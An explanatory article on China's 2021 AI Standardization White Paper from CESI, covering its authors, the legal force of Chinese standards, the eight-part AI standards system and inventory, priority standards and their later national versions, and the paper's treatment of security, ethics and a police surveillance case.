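# China's Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper, 2021 Edition

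## Who wrote the white paper and what had been built since 2018

The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* is a survey of technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) that the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) published in July 2021. CESI is a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). A technical standard is a shared written specification, such as a common vocabulary or a procedure for testing a chip. In the white paper, CESI describes China's AI industry, reviews standards work at home and abroad, sets out an official eight-part scheme for AI standards with a list of 215 existing and planned ones, and recommends next steps. The first edition appeared in January 2018. Etcetera Language Group made the English translation, dated September 2021, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging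 Technology (CSET).

### The authors

CESI uploaded the paper to its website on 21 July 2021. The title page lists CESI as the "compiling unit", below two "guidance units": the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group and the AI Subcommittee of the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee (the "national AI subcommittee").

These two bodies are less independent of CESI than they appear on the title page. CESI holds the secretariat of the national AI subcommittee, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that posts a standardization expert to China. CESI also leads the preparation of the standards system, and the working group brings together the participants in that work. The guidance unit for the first edition, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), was a department of the Standardization Administration of China, the government body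 in charge of national standards. So between the two editions, guidance passed, at least on paper, from a government office to expert bodies in which CESI has a large role.

The 2021 edition has 57 contributing institutions, including CESI, up from 30 in 2018. Only about ten of the 30 came back, among them Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime, iFlytek and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. The new contributors include Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary, Xiaomi, the face recognition company Megvii and the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Intel, Panasonic and all five Beijing universities on the first list dropped out, though Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities are on the second. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) noted in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that most drafters of the first edition came from the private sector and that civil society groups, which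 were leading similar discussions in the United States, were absent. The 2021 list has none either. CESI does not state who drafted which part, so it is hard to tell how much influence any one company had.

The paper has five chapters: a preface, a review of the industry, a survey of standards bodies, the standards system, and recommendations. Three appendices follow, with international projects, Chinese standards and examples of applications. In the preface CESI names five additions to the first edition:

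- an analysis of the AI industry along its production chain;
- an introduction to international models of how an AI system works and of its life cycle, from the initial phase through design, verification, deployment and operation to exit;
- a review of the key work of the main standards organizations;
- the framework and list of standards that carry out government guidelines of 2020;
- recommendations that draw on the progress made so far.

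Some of these are updates more than additions. According to Ding and colleagues, the first edition already had a survey of standards work in China and elsewhere and an appendix of 200 standards. The preface also calls the international models "internationally recognized", which was premature because they come from two drafts, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, and CESI's appendix lists both as still under study.

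### What force a Chinese standard has

A white paper is not a standard under Chinese law and binds nobody. The documents that CESI lists in it differ a good deal in legal force. The Standardization Law of November 2017, available in English as SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), sets the rules and recognises national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards.

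National standards are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory standards cover matters such as health, safety of life and property, and national security. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorises their approval, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails them. The Standardization Administration issues recommended national standards, which carry the prefix GB/T, and the state encourages but does not require their use. Industry standards are also recommended. The ministry responsible for an industry issues them, but only where no recommended national standard exists. Associations and industry alliances issue group standards, which carry the prefix T/. Their members adopt these by agreement, and anyone else may use them voluntarily. Provinces and individual companies can also issue standards.

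Voluntary standards still have some force. The law requires an enterprise to disclose which standards it follows, and the enterprise is liable under civil law if its products fall short of the technical requirements it has disclosed. Ding and colleagues go further and compare China's domestic, policy-oriented standards to a form of regulation, because auditors can hold companies to them even when they are not formally binding.

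CESI lists a sample of 15 group standards on AI, 13 of them already issued, the earliest in 2018. It attributes their quick appearance to the pace of the technology and the number of its applications. Nearly half come from the China Electronics Standardization Association.

### From the working group to the 2020 Guidelines

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017, called for research on a framework of AI standards. That December, MIIT's three-year action plan for the AI industry added a system for evaluating AI products. In 2018 the Standardization Administration then created an expert advisory group and the General Working Group, whose job was to coordinate companies, universities, research institutes and users.

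The national AI subcommittee followed in March 2020 according to CESI, or in April according to SESEC. The 2017 law requires recommended standards to be drafted and reviewed by a technical committee. AI had not had one of its own, and most of the work had been done in the parent committee for information technology. The new subcommittee is responsible for national standards on AI foundations, technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications, while robots, intelligent transport and information security stayed with other committees. It held its first plenary on 6 August 2020, with more than 70 experts attending in person and 300 online, according to SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021), and set up research groups on models and algorithms, chips and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness. MIIT formed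 a technical committee for AI industry standards only much later, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024).

Two days before that plenary, the Standardization Administration of China had issued its *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020), or 2020 Guidelines, jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and MIIT. The subcommittee was to work from this document. The text is dated 27 July 2020, so CESI places it in July, but the issuers printed it on 4 August and put it online on 9 August.

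The Guidelines set 2021 as the deadline for making the overall design of AI standardization clear, including how standards relate to one another, and for completing preliminary research on more than 20 key standards, some of them on ethics. They set 2023 as the deadline for an initial version of the whole system and a public platform for testing and verifying AI standards. Urgently needed standards on data, algorithms, systems and services had priority in the 2023 work, and ten fields were to come first, including manufacturing, finance, elder care and the courts.

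The Guidelines describe 63 directions for future standards but, as SESEC pointed out, do not list any standard already issued, under research or planned. CESI's list of 215 standards fills that gap and is probably the white paper's most practical contribution. The white paper is less helpful on the deadlines, because it refers only to the needs of "the next two years" and gives no count of finished research against the target of 20, although the first deadline fell in the year of publication.

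CESI also reports that in July 2020 China promoted a new international working group on affective computing, the branch of AI that deals with recognising and responding to human emotions. The group sits in the ISO/IEC subcommittee for user interfaces, which is developing a series of standards on the subject. It is the only international working group whose creation CESI credits to China.

### The international subcommittee

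ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organizations, run a joint technical committee for information technology called JTC 1. In October 2017, JTC 1 established an AI subcommittee, SC 42, which China's national AI subcommittee mirrors. CESI describes SC 42's groups and projects as they stood in 2021. The dates in the table come from a history of SC 42 by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and the project counts come from CESI's appendix.

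| Group | Subject | Set up | Projects, mid-2021 | Of these, issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | April 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| WG 2 | Data (at first only big data) | October 2018 | 11 | 5 |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | October 2018 | 10 | 2 |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | October 2018 | 3 | 1 |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | April 2019 | 3 | 0 |
| JWG 1 | Governance, jointly with SC 40 | by April 2019 | 1 | 0 |

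Membership also grew, from 19 countries with full rights at the first meeting in April 2018 to 31 by December 2020. ISO counted six published standards and 22 under development that December. Half a year later, CESI counted eight published and 23 under development, which is consistent with ISO's figures.

Despite this structure, SC 42 had issued only eight documents. Five came from WG 2 and concern big data, a programme that SC 42 took over from an older JTC 1 group. The other three are technical reports, which inform readers but set no requirements. In mid-2021 there were almost no finished international standards on AI proper for China to adopt or contradict, so those who wanted to shape the coming ones had good reason to take part in the committee's work.

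According to Ding and colleagues, countries competed hard for the secretariat of SC 42 before it went to the American National Standards Institute, and China got the first meeting, in Beijing, as a consolation of sorts. The chair, Wael Diab, was then a senior director at Huawei, though he represents the United States. A Chinese convenor has led WG 5 since it began as a study group. CESI's account of SC 42 comes partly from people who worked in it. Three names on CESI's list of individual contributors also appear in the records of ISO/IEC JTC 1: Zhang Qun and Sun Ning as secretaries of SC 42 groups, and Ma Wanzhong as editor of a report on computational methods.

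### The diagnosis of China's AI industry

CESI divides the AI industry into a base layer of chips, data and computing resources, a technology layer of algorithms and software frameworks, and an application layer. Its case for more standards starts from its view that China is strong in applications but weak in the layers below, with a "serious phenomenon of emphasizing application while neglecting the basics".

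The clearest example is the deep learning framework, the software library developers use to build and train neural networks. China has several, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. But CESI concedes that the American TensorFlow and PyTorch remain the mainstream frameworks, and that the Chinese ones started late and rely on foreign ecosystems for algorithms, chips, devices and applications. Specialised AI chips came late too. They are hard to combine because their instruction sets (the basic commands a chip can carry out) vary with the chip's intended use, and there is no uniform standard for them. The compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a given chip, come from many suppliers, and there is no common measure of how complete or efficient they are.

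CESI also finds no mature benchmark for either functionality or performance. Existing benchmarks largely repeat one another's content and models while leaving other things out. The lack of good benchmarks matters as much for models as for hardware. CESI warns that a trained model can do much worse when conditions differ from those of its training, and that changes to its input too small for people to see or hear can make it give wrong results. Without an agreed test, buyers have no good way to measure how serious either problem is in a given product.

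A standard could solve only some of these problems. A committee can write a common interface between frameworks and chips, or a test procedure for servers, and CESI has both among its priorities. Neither would make up for a late start in chip design, although a common interface might make it easier to attract users to a new chip. One of the easier problems, moving a model from one framework to another, already has an open format, ONNX, which CESI includes in its survey. Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon released ONNX in 2017 without waiting for a standards committee, and Huawei is among the hardware makers that support it.

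The record of committees and standards is solid, but the market figures are much weaker. Most entries in the record have a number and a status that others can check, and it matches outside sources apart from small differences in dates. For the market figures, CESI credits McKinsey with the estimate that AI can create $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion in business value a year, the research firm IDC with a forecast that China's AI market would reach $97.9 billion by 2023, and MEMS Consulting with a figure of $17.38 billion for image perception worldwide by the same year. It gives no title or date for any of these reports and does not explain what they count as AI. SESEC put China's core AI industry at 325.1 billion yuan in 2020, or about $50 billion, but it may well have used a different definition.

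CESI names no source for other claims, such as that Chinese image recognition and speech technology have reached a leading level globally, or that a complete industry chain has formed around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. The list of weaknesses also mostly lacks sources, but it is somewhat easier to believe because an institute under the industry ministry has little to gain from criticizing the industry. CESI does have an interest in proposing standards as the remedy, since its work is standardization. In the section on why AI needs standards, CESI asserts that they speed up innovation, keep the industry's growth healthy and guarantee product quality, but it cites no case in which an AI standard has done so.

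## The eight-part standards system and the standards that filled it

CESI took the eight-part standards system from the 2020 Guidelines with little change and added an inventory of 215 standards. The system sets out where the government wanted standards, and readers can use the inventory to check how closely the standards China's committees had produced matched those aims.

### The eight parts

The Standardization Administration of China and its four co-issuers lettered the parts A to H and divided them into 45 subcategories. The subcategories of Part A, the foundations, are terminology, reference architecture (a common description of the components of an AI system and how they interact), and testing and evaluation. T/CESA 1039-2019, a group standard for grading machine translation, is one of the testing and evaluation standards.

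Parts B to G form a stack. At the bottom, part B covers the non-AI technologies that support AI: big data, the Internet of Things, cloud and edge computing, sensors and storage. Its few entries include an interface specification for smart hotel platforms (GB/T 37976-2019). Part C, basic software and hardware, covers chips, system software such as compilers, and development frameworks. A typical entry is the test method for deep learning chips used in the cloud (T/CESA 1119-2020). Part D covers general technologies shared by many applications: machine learning, knowledge graphs (stores of facts linked to one another), brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and pattern recognition. The group standard T/CESA 1034-2019, for example, sets sample sizes and algorithm requirements for machine learning from small samples.

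Part E covers the technologies of particular fields: natural language, speech, computer vision, biometrics, virtual reality and human-computer interaction. It includes the format for exchanging face images (GB/T 26237.5-2014). Part F covers products and services, such as cleaning robots (GB/T 37416-2019). Part G, the top layer, covers 16 industries from manufacturing to courts and gaming. Its agriculture standards include safety requirements for weeding robots (GB/T 36013-2018). Part H, the last, covers security and ethics and includes the standard for iris recognition systems (GB/T 20979-2019).

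In the official diagram, A and H are columns to the left and right of the stack. A is separate because every other part uses its vocabulary and testing principles, and H because security and ethical requirements can apply to data, algorithms, platforms and finished products. Under the Guidelines, H is also meant to establish a compliance system for AI. A company that makes diagnostic software, for instance, would find its medical requirements in G, its definitions in A and its security requirements in H.

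The system's outer boundary is less clear. China already had official guidelines for standards on smart manufacturing, robots and connected vehicles, which CESI reviewed to avoid contradictions. Where these fields overlap with AI, the system is supposed to include only what is "strongly related to AI". CESI does not follow this rule in the inventory, which lists a smart city standard on budgeting for software services, general conditions for forging robots and a test standard for networked set-top boxes.

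### What the inventory contains

The table counts the rows of CESI's appendix. The year in a standard's number gives its date.

| Part | Rows | Issued before 2018 | Issued 2018–2021 | Under study or in review | To be developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Foundations | 14 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B Supporting technology | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C Basic software and hardware | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D General technologies | 11 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
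| E Field technologies | 60 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| F Products and services | 30 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| G Industry applications | 58 | 10 | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| H Security and ethics | 33 | 9 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 215 | 64 | 98 | 43 | 10 |

The total of 215 counts rows, and five of them are repeats, which leaves 210 different entries. Four parts of a standard on speech interaction, GB/T 36464.2 to 36464.5, appear once under speech and again under the product or industry they serve. The project on testing AI servers also appears twice, the second time under smart terminals, which looks like a mistake. The correct count may be 209, because two planned specifications for computer vision systems, one on "trustworthiness" and one on "reliability", could be a single project that the translators rendered in two ways. CESI also gives the plan number 20192139-T-469 to two standards, one on platform computing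 resources and one on knowledge graphs. Their subjects are clearly different, so the number must be wrong for one of them, but this does not change the count.

About 60 percent of the issued standards date from 2018 or later, but 83 of those 98 are from 2018 and 2019, before the Guidelines existed, and only 15 are from 2020 or 2021. Some of the recent ones are probably revisions rather than new standards, such as GB/T 16977-2019 on robot coordinate systems, whose low serial number suggests a much older original. So the new system mostly organized standards that committees had already written for other reasons. This is not surprising a year after the Guidelines, since a national standard usually takes longer than that to develop.

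Much of the older work, and a good deal of the newer, concerns fields neighbouring AI. Biometrics accounts for 32 entries in part E, smart cities for 23 in part G, and robots for 32 across parts F and G, which together make up 40 percent of the list. All 11 entries under smart manufacturing are about robots, although the Guidelines also called for standards on predictive maintenance and process optimization.

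Only 17 of the 162 issued entries on CESI's list have AI in their titles. Four are national vocabularies from 2001 to 2006, and the other 13 are group standards of the China Electronics Standardization Association. The list therefore shows no national standard with AI in its title issued between the start of the deep learning boom and mid-2021. Titles are a crude test, because a standard on speech recognition is about AI whatever it is called. But nearly a third of the unissued entries name AI, so the list gives a better idea of where the work was heading than of what was finished.

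Several group standards also seem to have served as first drafts for national ones. CESI lists group standards on data labelling, AI service capability, temperature screening and medical imaging as issued, and projects with nearly the same titles as under study or to be developed. Of these projects, only the one on data labelling has a national plan number so far. This route let companies use a specification before it went through the slower national procedure.

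### The empty subcategories

Nineteen of the 45 named subcategories have no entry. Nine of these are industries: education, commerce, energy, finance, government, public security, environmental protection, courts and gaming. The others are reference architecture, big data, edge computing, smart sensors, system software, development frameworks, brain-inspired computing, quantum computing, pattern recognition and smart vehicles. Four more subcategories, including natural language processing and knowledge graphs, have entries but no issued standards. The Standardization Administration of China planned the natural language subcategory in great detail, from word segmentation to question answering, but CESI could list only one planned standard, on speech translation.

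There were also gaps in fields that the government considered urgent. Of the ten fields that the Guidelines prioritized for 2023, finance, environmental protection, education and justice had no entry in 2021.

China may have had relevant standards even where a subcategory is empty, because CESI counted only the work of the organizations it had surveyed. All the group standards in the appendix come from one association, and the inventory omits eight of the 15 group standards in CESI's own sample. One of the eight, T/CMAX 116-01-2020, covers road tests for autonomous vehicles and would have fitted the empty subcategory for smart vehicles.

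Some gaps result only from how CESI classified the standards. The Guidelines place the representation and compression of neural networks under development frameworks, but CESI lists its project on that subject under machine learning. It also lists the planned standard on adapting frameworks to different chips under "Other" in part C, and leaves the subcategory for frameworks empty.

A subcategory that already contained standards could still be far from settled. CESI lists three issued group standards for testing deep learning chips in the cloud, at the edge of a network and in end devices. 陈 (2021) reported in *落实“人工智能+”，人工智能芯片标准化是关键* that a few months later CESI brought together 39 organizations, including Huawei and Intel, which agreed to concentrate on test standards for chips in the same three settings. In the same article, Han Yinhe of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described Chinese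 work on evaluating AI chips as still at an early stage and far from meeting domestic needs.

### One entry from plan to standard

In 2021, the entry for AI terminology in part A had the plan number 20190851-T-469 and the status "under study". The first four digits are the year of the plan, and the next four are a serial number. T stands for *tuijian*, or recommended, and 469 is the code for the Standardization Administration, the responsible department.

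The project appears to have become the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 41867-2022* (2022), which has the same title. The market regulator and the Standardization Administration published the standard on 12 October 2022, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. GB stands for *guobiao*, or national standard, and T for recommended, followed by the serial number and year of issue. The whole process took about three years. CESI heads the list of drafters, which also includes Huawei, Baidu, Hikvision, IBM's Chinese subsidiary, Tsinghua University and the National University of Defense Technology.

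The terminology standard groups its terms under four headings: basic terms, general technologies, field technologies, and safety and ethics. These correspond to parts A, D, E and H of the standards system, so the system shaped the contents of at least this standard as well as its classification. The terminology standard has also served the purpose of part A, since several later standards on AI computing take their definitions from it, including the definition of an AI server.

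### The ten standards that CESI put first

CESI picks ten standards from the inventory for drafting, testing and pilot use "in the near future". Four concern computing infrastructure: adapting deep learning frameworks to several kinds of hardware, virtualizing computing resources, testing AI servers, and the computing resources of AI platforms. Three concern machine learning: specifications for machine learning systems, procedures for labelling data, and a way to represent and compress convolutional neural networks, the type common in image recognition. One is for grading the maturity of companies that provide AI services. The last two, on risk assessment and privacy-protecting machine learning, belong to part H.

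In mid-2021 six of the ten were under study and work on the other four had not begun. None belongs mainly to parts E, F or G, although those parts hold 148 of the 215 rows. This fits CESI's complaint that China neglected the basics in favour of applications, and it is probably the clearest sign in the white paper of what CESI thought was missing.

#### Adapting frameworks to several kinds of chip

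A deep learning framework breaks a model into operators, which are basic mathematical steps such as multiplying two matrices. Each kind of chip needs its own versions of these operators, so without a common interface, every pairing of framework and chip requires separate engineering. A new chip maker has to do this work before anyone can use its chips.

CESI planned two interfaces between framework and chip, one giving the framework access to the device and the other giving it access to the chip's versions of the operators. Both would cover training, which runs on server chips, and inference (running a finished model), which may also happen on phones or edge devices. Testers would score each adaptation of a framework to a chip on measures such as ease of installation, the operators and models it supports, training performance and stability.

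The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45079-2024* (2024) follows this plan fairly closely. It sets separate interface and functional requirements for training and inference, with test methods for each. It sets no requirements for the hardware itself, so chip makers can still design their chips freely. Baidu took part in the drafting, along with Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Enflame. Huawei, which has both a framework and its own AI chips, is not among the drafters, and neither is any foreign company. The standard would help smaller chip makers most if the main frameworks adopted it, which Huawei's absence makes somewhat uncertain. Two national standards on the operators themselves, GB/T 46069.1 and 46069.2, followed in 2025.

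#### Virtualizing computing resources

CESI also reports that AI hardware is often partly idle. Virtualization addresses this by separating the computing power a user sees from the physical card that supplies it. In CESI's design, software divides accelerator cards of various types into "computing instances" of different sizes and puts them in a common pool. A user writes an algorithm in a deep learning framework and submits it to a scheduler, which assigns a whole card or part of one based on the task and what is free in the pool. The scheduler reaches every type of card through the same interface, so users do not need to know which card runs their task.

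The apparent successor is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45401.1-2025* (2025). Its title has changed to "virtualization and scheduling", but it still covers the pool, the instances and the different types of processor. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. A second part covers computing tasks distributed over several devices.

Scheduling was also originally part of another priority project, on platform computing resources. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 42018-2022* (2022), which completed that project, sets technical requirements for servers, accelerator cards and virtual resources but appears to leave out their management and scheduling, which the 2025 standard covers.

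#### Testing AI servers

The AI server project aims to make comparisons between competing systems fair. CESI planned common rules, scenarios and measures for both training and inference. SESEC's *China's Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems* gives the drafters' reasons for not relying on existing benchmarks such as MLPerf. They thought specifications for general servers used measures, such as running time and energy use, that do not capture AI performance well. They also thought that tests on public models and datasets were a poor guide for specific industries, and that existing benchmarks measured only steady running rather than real operating conditions.

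The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45087-2024* (2024) includes the operator library, framework and compiler in the system under test, as well as the hardware. This is sensible because the same chip can perform very differently with better software, but it means that a good score cannot be credited to the chip alone. The test scenarios include image recognition, recommendation, speech, face recognition and multimodal models, and participants must follow binding rules on how they disclose their test code. Intel's and AMD's Chinese subsidiaries helped draft the standard with Huawei. SESEC also names Nvidia as a participant during the work, but Nvidia is not on the final list.

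CESI, which coordinated the standard, holds a patent that the test method may involve. It has promised to license the patent on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so it could earn money from the standard's use.

SESEC describes the project as a trial of developing a standard in China and internationally at the same time. The international work went through IEEE, the engineers' association, which published its version in 2022. SESEC's date of 2019 for the Chinese group standard can hardly be right, because CESI still had the group project under study in 2021, with a plan number from 2020.

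#### How long they took

At least five of the ten have become national standards. The titles for machine learning systems and virtualization changed, so those two matches are inferred from the subject.

| Priority standard | Status in mid-2021 | National standard | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform computing resources | Under study | GB/T 42018-2022 | October 2022 |
| Machine learning systems | Under study | GB/T 43782-2024 | 2024 |
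| Adapting frameworks to several chips | To be developed | GB/T 45079-2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Testing AI servers | Under study | GB/T 45087-2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Virtualizing computing resources | To be developed | GB/T 45401.1-2025 | 28 February 2025 |

Only one of these five met the Guidelines' 2023 deadline for an initial system. The other four came out in 2024 and 2025, a long wait in a field where hardware and models change every year.

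CESI warns that the need for standards can change suddenly, calls for regular updates, and states that the system "does not represent the trend or goal of AI technology". The caution was justified. No title in the 2021 inventory mentions large pre-trained models, the kind behind today's chatbots, but the introduction to the 2024 server standard names them as something the servers must handle. By September 2024, according to SESEC, the national AI subcommittee was working with industry authorities on standards for large models in steel, healthcare, government services and finance. The subcategories for government services and finance had been empty in 2021.

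## How the paper treats trustworthiness, security and ethics

The English translation titles Part H of the standards system "Safety and ethics" in the main text and "Security and ethics" in the appendix. Both words translate *anquan* (安全), which covers protection from both attackers and accidents. The same translators had earlier chosen "security" whenever the meaning was debatable in the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) from TC260, China's national technical committee for information security standards. Under TC260's definition of AI security, which includes both meanings, developers and operators should prevent attacks, intrusion, illegal use and accidents so that a system stays stable and reliable.

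The English wording for trustworthiness varies even more. CESI describes the Trustworthiness Working Group of the international AI subcommittee as working on AI "credibility". In TC260's paper, standards for algorithm models concern "trustworthiness" in the text and "reliability" in the diagram. All three words probably translate *kexin* (可信), but they mean different things in English. For example, a lending system that gives the same unfair answer every time is reliable but not trustworthy.

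CESI does not define trustworthiness, but TC260 takes a definition from a draft of the international report ISO/IEC TR 24028, which describes it as the degree to which people can depend on an AI system. The draft proposes to establish trustworthiness through transparency, verifiability, explicability and controllability.

### Two sentences on ethics and a borrowed life cycle

CESI's own discussion of AI ethics takes up two sentences. CESI writes that people have been slow to understand the moral hazards of AI products, and that these products lack robust ethical controls while gaining more power to decide for themselves. It expects more ethical problems as a result. It gives no example of a harm and does not explain what an ethical control would be. None of its five closing recommendations mentions ethics, privacy or security.

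CESI identifies two weaknesses in trained models, poor generalization and vulnerability to adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs). It presents both as bottlenecks for algorithms and does not discuss who might get hurt. TC260 is more concrete, citing an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues in which small changes to a stop sign made a detection system misclassify it as a speed limit sign. It also cites a finding that more accurate models are generally less robust against such attacks. If that holds, a buyer who picks a model by test score alone may get one that is easier to fool.

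The life cycle model is more systematic. CESI takes it from the draft of ISO/IEC 22989, which adapts an older life cycle for systems and software. Its seven stages run from the initial phase to the system's exit and include a re-evaluation after the system has gone into operation. Five layers run across all the stages:

- development and operations;
- traceability, transparency and explainability;
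- security and privacy;
- risk management;
- governance.

Under this arrangement, a developer cannot leave security or transparency to a final check. Traceability, for example, would require records of the training data during design and logs of the system's decisions during operation. Re-evaluation can show the operator that conditions have changed since training, which is when poor generalization causes harm. CESI explains the model in one paragraph and sets no requirements for any stage.

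CESI's summaries of international reports have more substance. According to CESI, ISO/IEC TR 24028 analyses the technical vulnerabilities of AI systems and ways to reduce them. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of a neural network. Statistical methods measure the network's performance over many inputs, formal methods prove mathematically that it has a given property, and empirical methods rely on trials. Both reports were out by mid-2021, but three other documents were still in progress: ISO/IEC TR 24027 on the causes and types of bias and how to reduce it, ISO/IEC 23894 on applying the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO/IEC TR 24368 on ethical and societal concerns. CESI does not say which of the five China should adopt.

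CESI's discussion of ethics mostly covers work abroad, including Japan's principles for human-centric AI, the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI and the IEEE's ethical standards. It writes that European countries "are more concerned about the ethical risks of security, privacy, and dignity". But China also had its own ethics documents, including TC260's. In April 2019 the General Working Group, one of the two guidance units for CESI's paper, published a report on the ethical risks of AI. Two months later an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles, including fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility. CESI mentions neither the report nor the principles, so its survey makes ethics look more like a foreign concern than it was.

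### What part H was supposed to contain

The 2020 Guidelines, issued by the Standardization Administration of China and other bodies, call for six kinds of security standard. They also call for ethics standards on how AI services affect "traditional moral ethics and the legal order", mainly in healthcare, transport and emergency rescue. The table compares these requests with the closest entries in CESI's list.

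| Kind of standard | What the Guidelines wanted | Closest entries in part H, mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security | Terms, a reference architecture, basic requirements | None specific to AI |
| Data, algorithms and models | Data security, privacy, reliable models | Biometric information protection (under study); privacy-protecting machine learning (to be developed) |
| Technology and systems | Secure open-source frameworks, engineering and computing facilities | None specific to AI |
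| Management and services | Risk management, supply chains, secure operations | Risk assessment model (under study, listed under ethics) |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests for algorithms, systems and service platforms | None specific to AI |
| Products and applications | Door locks, speakers, risk control, customer service | Iris and fingerprint recognition (issued); smart home security (under study) |
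| Ethics | Healthcare, transport, emergency rescue | Risk assessment model, for AI products in general |

Part H has 32 entries on security and privacy and one on ethics. Of the 32, eight cover phones, mobile software and the servers that support them. Six cover industrial control systems, six cover radio tags, smart cards and cryptographic keys, and six cover connected devices, homes and cities. Five cover biometrics, and the last is the planned standard on privacy-protecting machine learning.

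Only that standard and the risk assessment model have AI in their titles, and neither was finished. The rest could still be useful to an AI company, since a model running on a phone depends on the phone's security. But a firewall protects a factory network whether or not the factory uses AI, and it doesn't prevent a model from being biased or easily fooled.

Every entry in part H except those two has "information security technology" in its title, so in practice *anquan* there mainly means security. Standards for physical safety are listed elsewhere. For example, CESI lists safety requirements for personal assistant robots under products. Anyone who reads only part H will therefore underestimate China's work on safety.

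The list also leaves out standards that would have fitted part H well. According to TC260, by October 2019 the committee had published GB/T 35273, on the security of personal information, and GB/T 37964, on removing identifying details from it. It was also working on standards for smart door locks and for the security of face recognition in identity checks. CESI's inventory includes none of these, nor T/AI 110.1-2020, a group standard on visual privacy that CESI lists in another chapter as issued. That standard would have been the only finished one in part H with AI in its title.

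### The risk assessment model

The only ethics entry is one of CESI's ten priorities. Its plan number is CESA-2021-2-006, so it began in 2021 as a group standard project of the China Electronics Standardization Association. According to CESI, product developers, users and outside assessors could use it to judge how risky an AI product is.

An assessor would first divide a product's risk into three branches. *Technology risk* comes from the product itself and divides into data, the algorithm model and the system. *Management risk* comes from the organization responsible for the product and covers that organization's design, personnel and processes. *Application risk* comes from use and divides into "subject risk" and "rights risk". "Subject risk" is unclear in English and may concern the people and organizations involved.

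CESI names about 30 indicators below the divisions without explaining them, but most are easy to place. Completeness, currentness and confidentiality are properties of data. Robustness, bias and transparency fit the algorithm model, while fault tolerance, traceability and controllability fit the system as a whole. The management indicators include staff turnover, training, accountability and independent auditing. Privacy, fairness, the right to know and "goodness" fit best under rights risk.

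Finally, the assessor would compare the product with the requirements and assign it a risk level. The standard is supposed to supply the levels, the requirements and the assessment method.

Suppose an office installs a face recognition gate. An assessor might check whether the training photographs are recent and cover the kinds of people who work there, whether a patterned scarf can cause recognition errors, and whether a guard can open the gate when the camera fails. Under management, the assessor would ask who answers for mistakes and whether anyone independent audits the system. Under application, the assessor would ask whether employees and visitors know that the gate scans their faces, and what happens to the images.

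Suppose each employee uses the gate once a day, and it wrongly turns away four of 400 employees in one ethnic group and five of 100 in another. The overall error rate is 1.8 percent, which may look acceptable, but the rate is 1 percent for the first group and 5 percent for the second. An assessor who checked only accuracy could miss this difference, which a check for bias and fairness should reveal.

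CESI does not specify how large a gap would raise the risk level, or whether good management could make up for it. It gives no weights for the indicators and no rule for combining them, so two assessors could easily reach different levels for the same gate. The model is a good checklist, broader than most of part H would suggest, but as presented in the white paper it is not yet a method of measurement. The model also has no special indicators for healthcare, transport or emergency rescue, the fields where the Guidelines call for ethics standards first.

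### Computer vision and private data

CESI's plans for trustworthy computer vision are less developed. It lists two specifications, which may be a single project, and neither had a plan number yet. CESI does not describe them or include them among its ten priorities, although it says computer vision is already used in dozens of fields, including public security.

Privacy-protecting machine learning, one of the ten, covers ways to train or use a model without exposing the data behind it. In federated learning, for instance, several hospitals train a shared model by each training it on their own patients' records and exchanging updates to the model, not the records. CESI wanted the standard to set out a technical framework and process, and functional, non-functional and security requirements. Companies and outside assessors could apply it from design through to maintenance.

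Such a standard would deal with only part of the privacy problem. Federated learning can keep a hospital's records inside the hospital, but the hospital may still lack permission to use them for training. TC260 treats this as a separate risk and lists excessive collection, use beyond what people agreed to, and the difficulty of withdrawing one's data from a trained model.

### The nine application cases

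CESI ends the white paper with nine examples of AI in use, each from a company that built the system. The examples are a fair test of how far the paper's concern with trust and ethics extended to real products.

The ninth is a police system that the Chinese company Intellifusion delivered in 2019 to the Shuangliu branch of the Chengdu public security bureau. The system combines images of faces, bodies and vehicles with phone and Wi-Fi data, and builds files on people and their movements. According to CESI, the system had collected more than 3.2 billion images of people since August 2019, and officers had made more than 231,750 face searches. CESI credits it with helping police make more than 950 arrests and find more than 200 missing people.

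The case mentions neither privacy nor error rates. The results come to roughly one arrest or missing person found for every 200 searches, but this ratio is a poor measure of accuracy because one investigation can take many searches. How often the system pointed to the wrong person matters more. With so many images, even a very low error rate could be a problem. If a system compared 3.2 billion images with the face of one wanted person and made a false match once in a million comparisons, it would produce 3,200 false matches.

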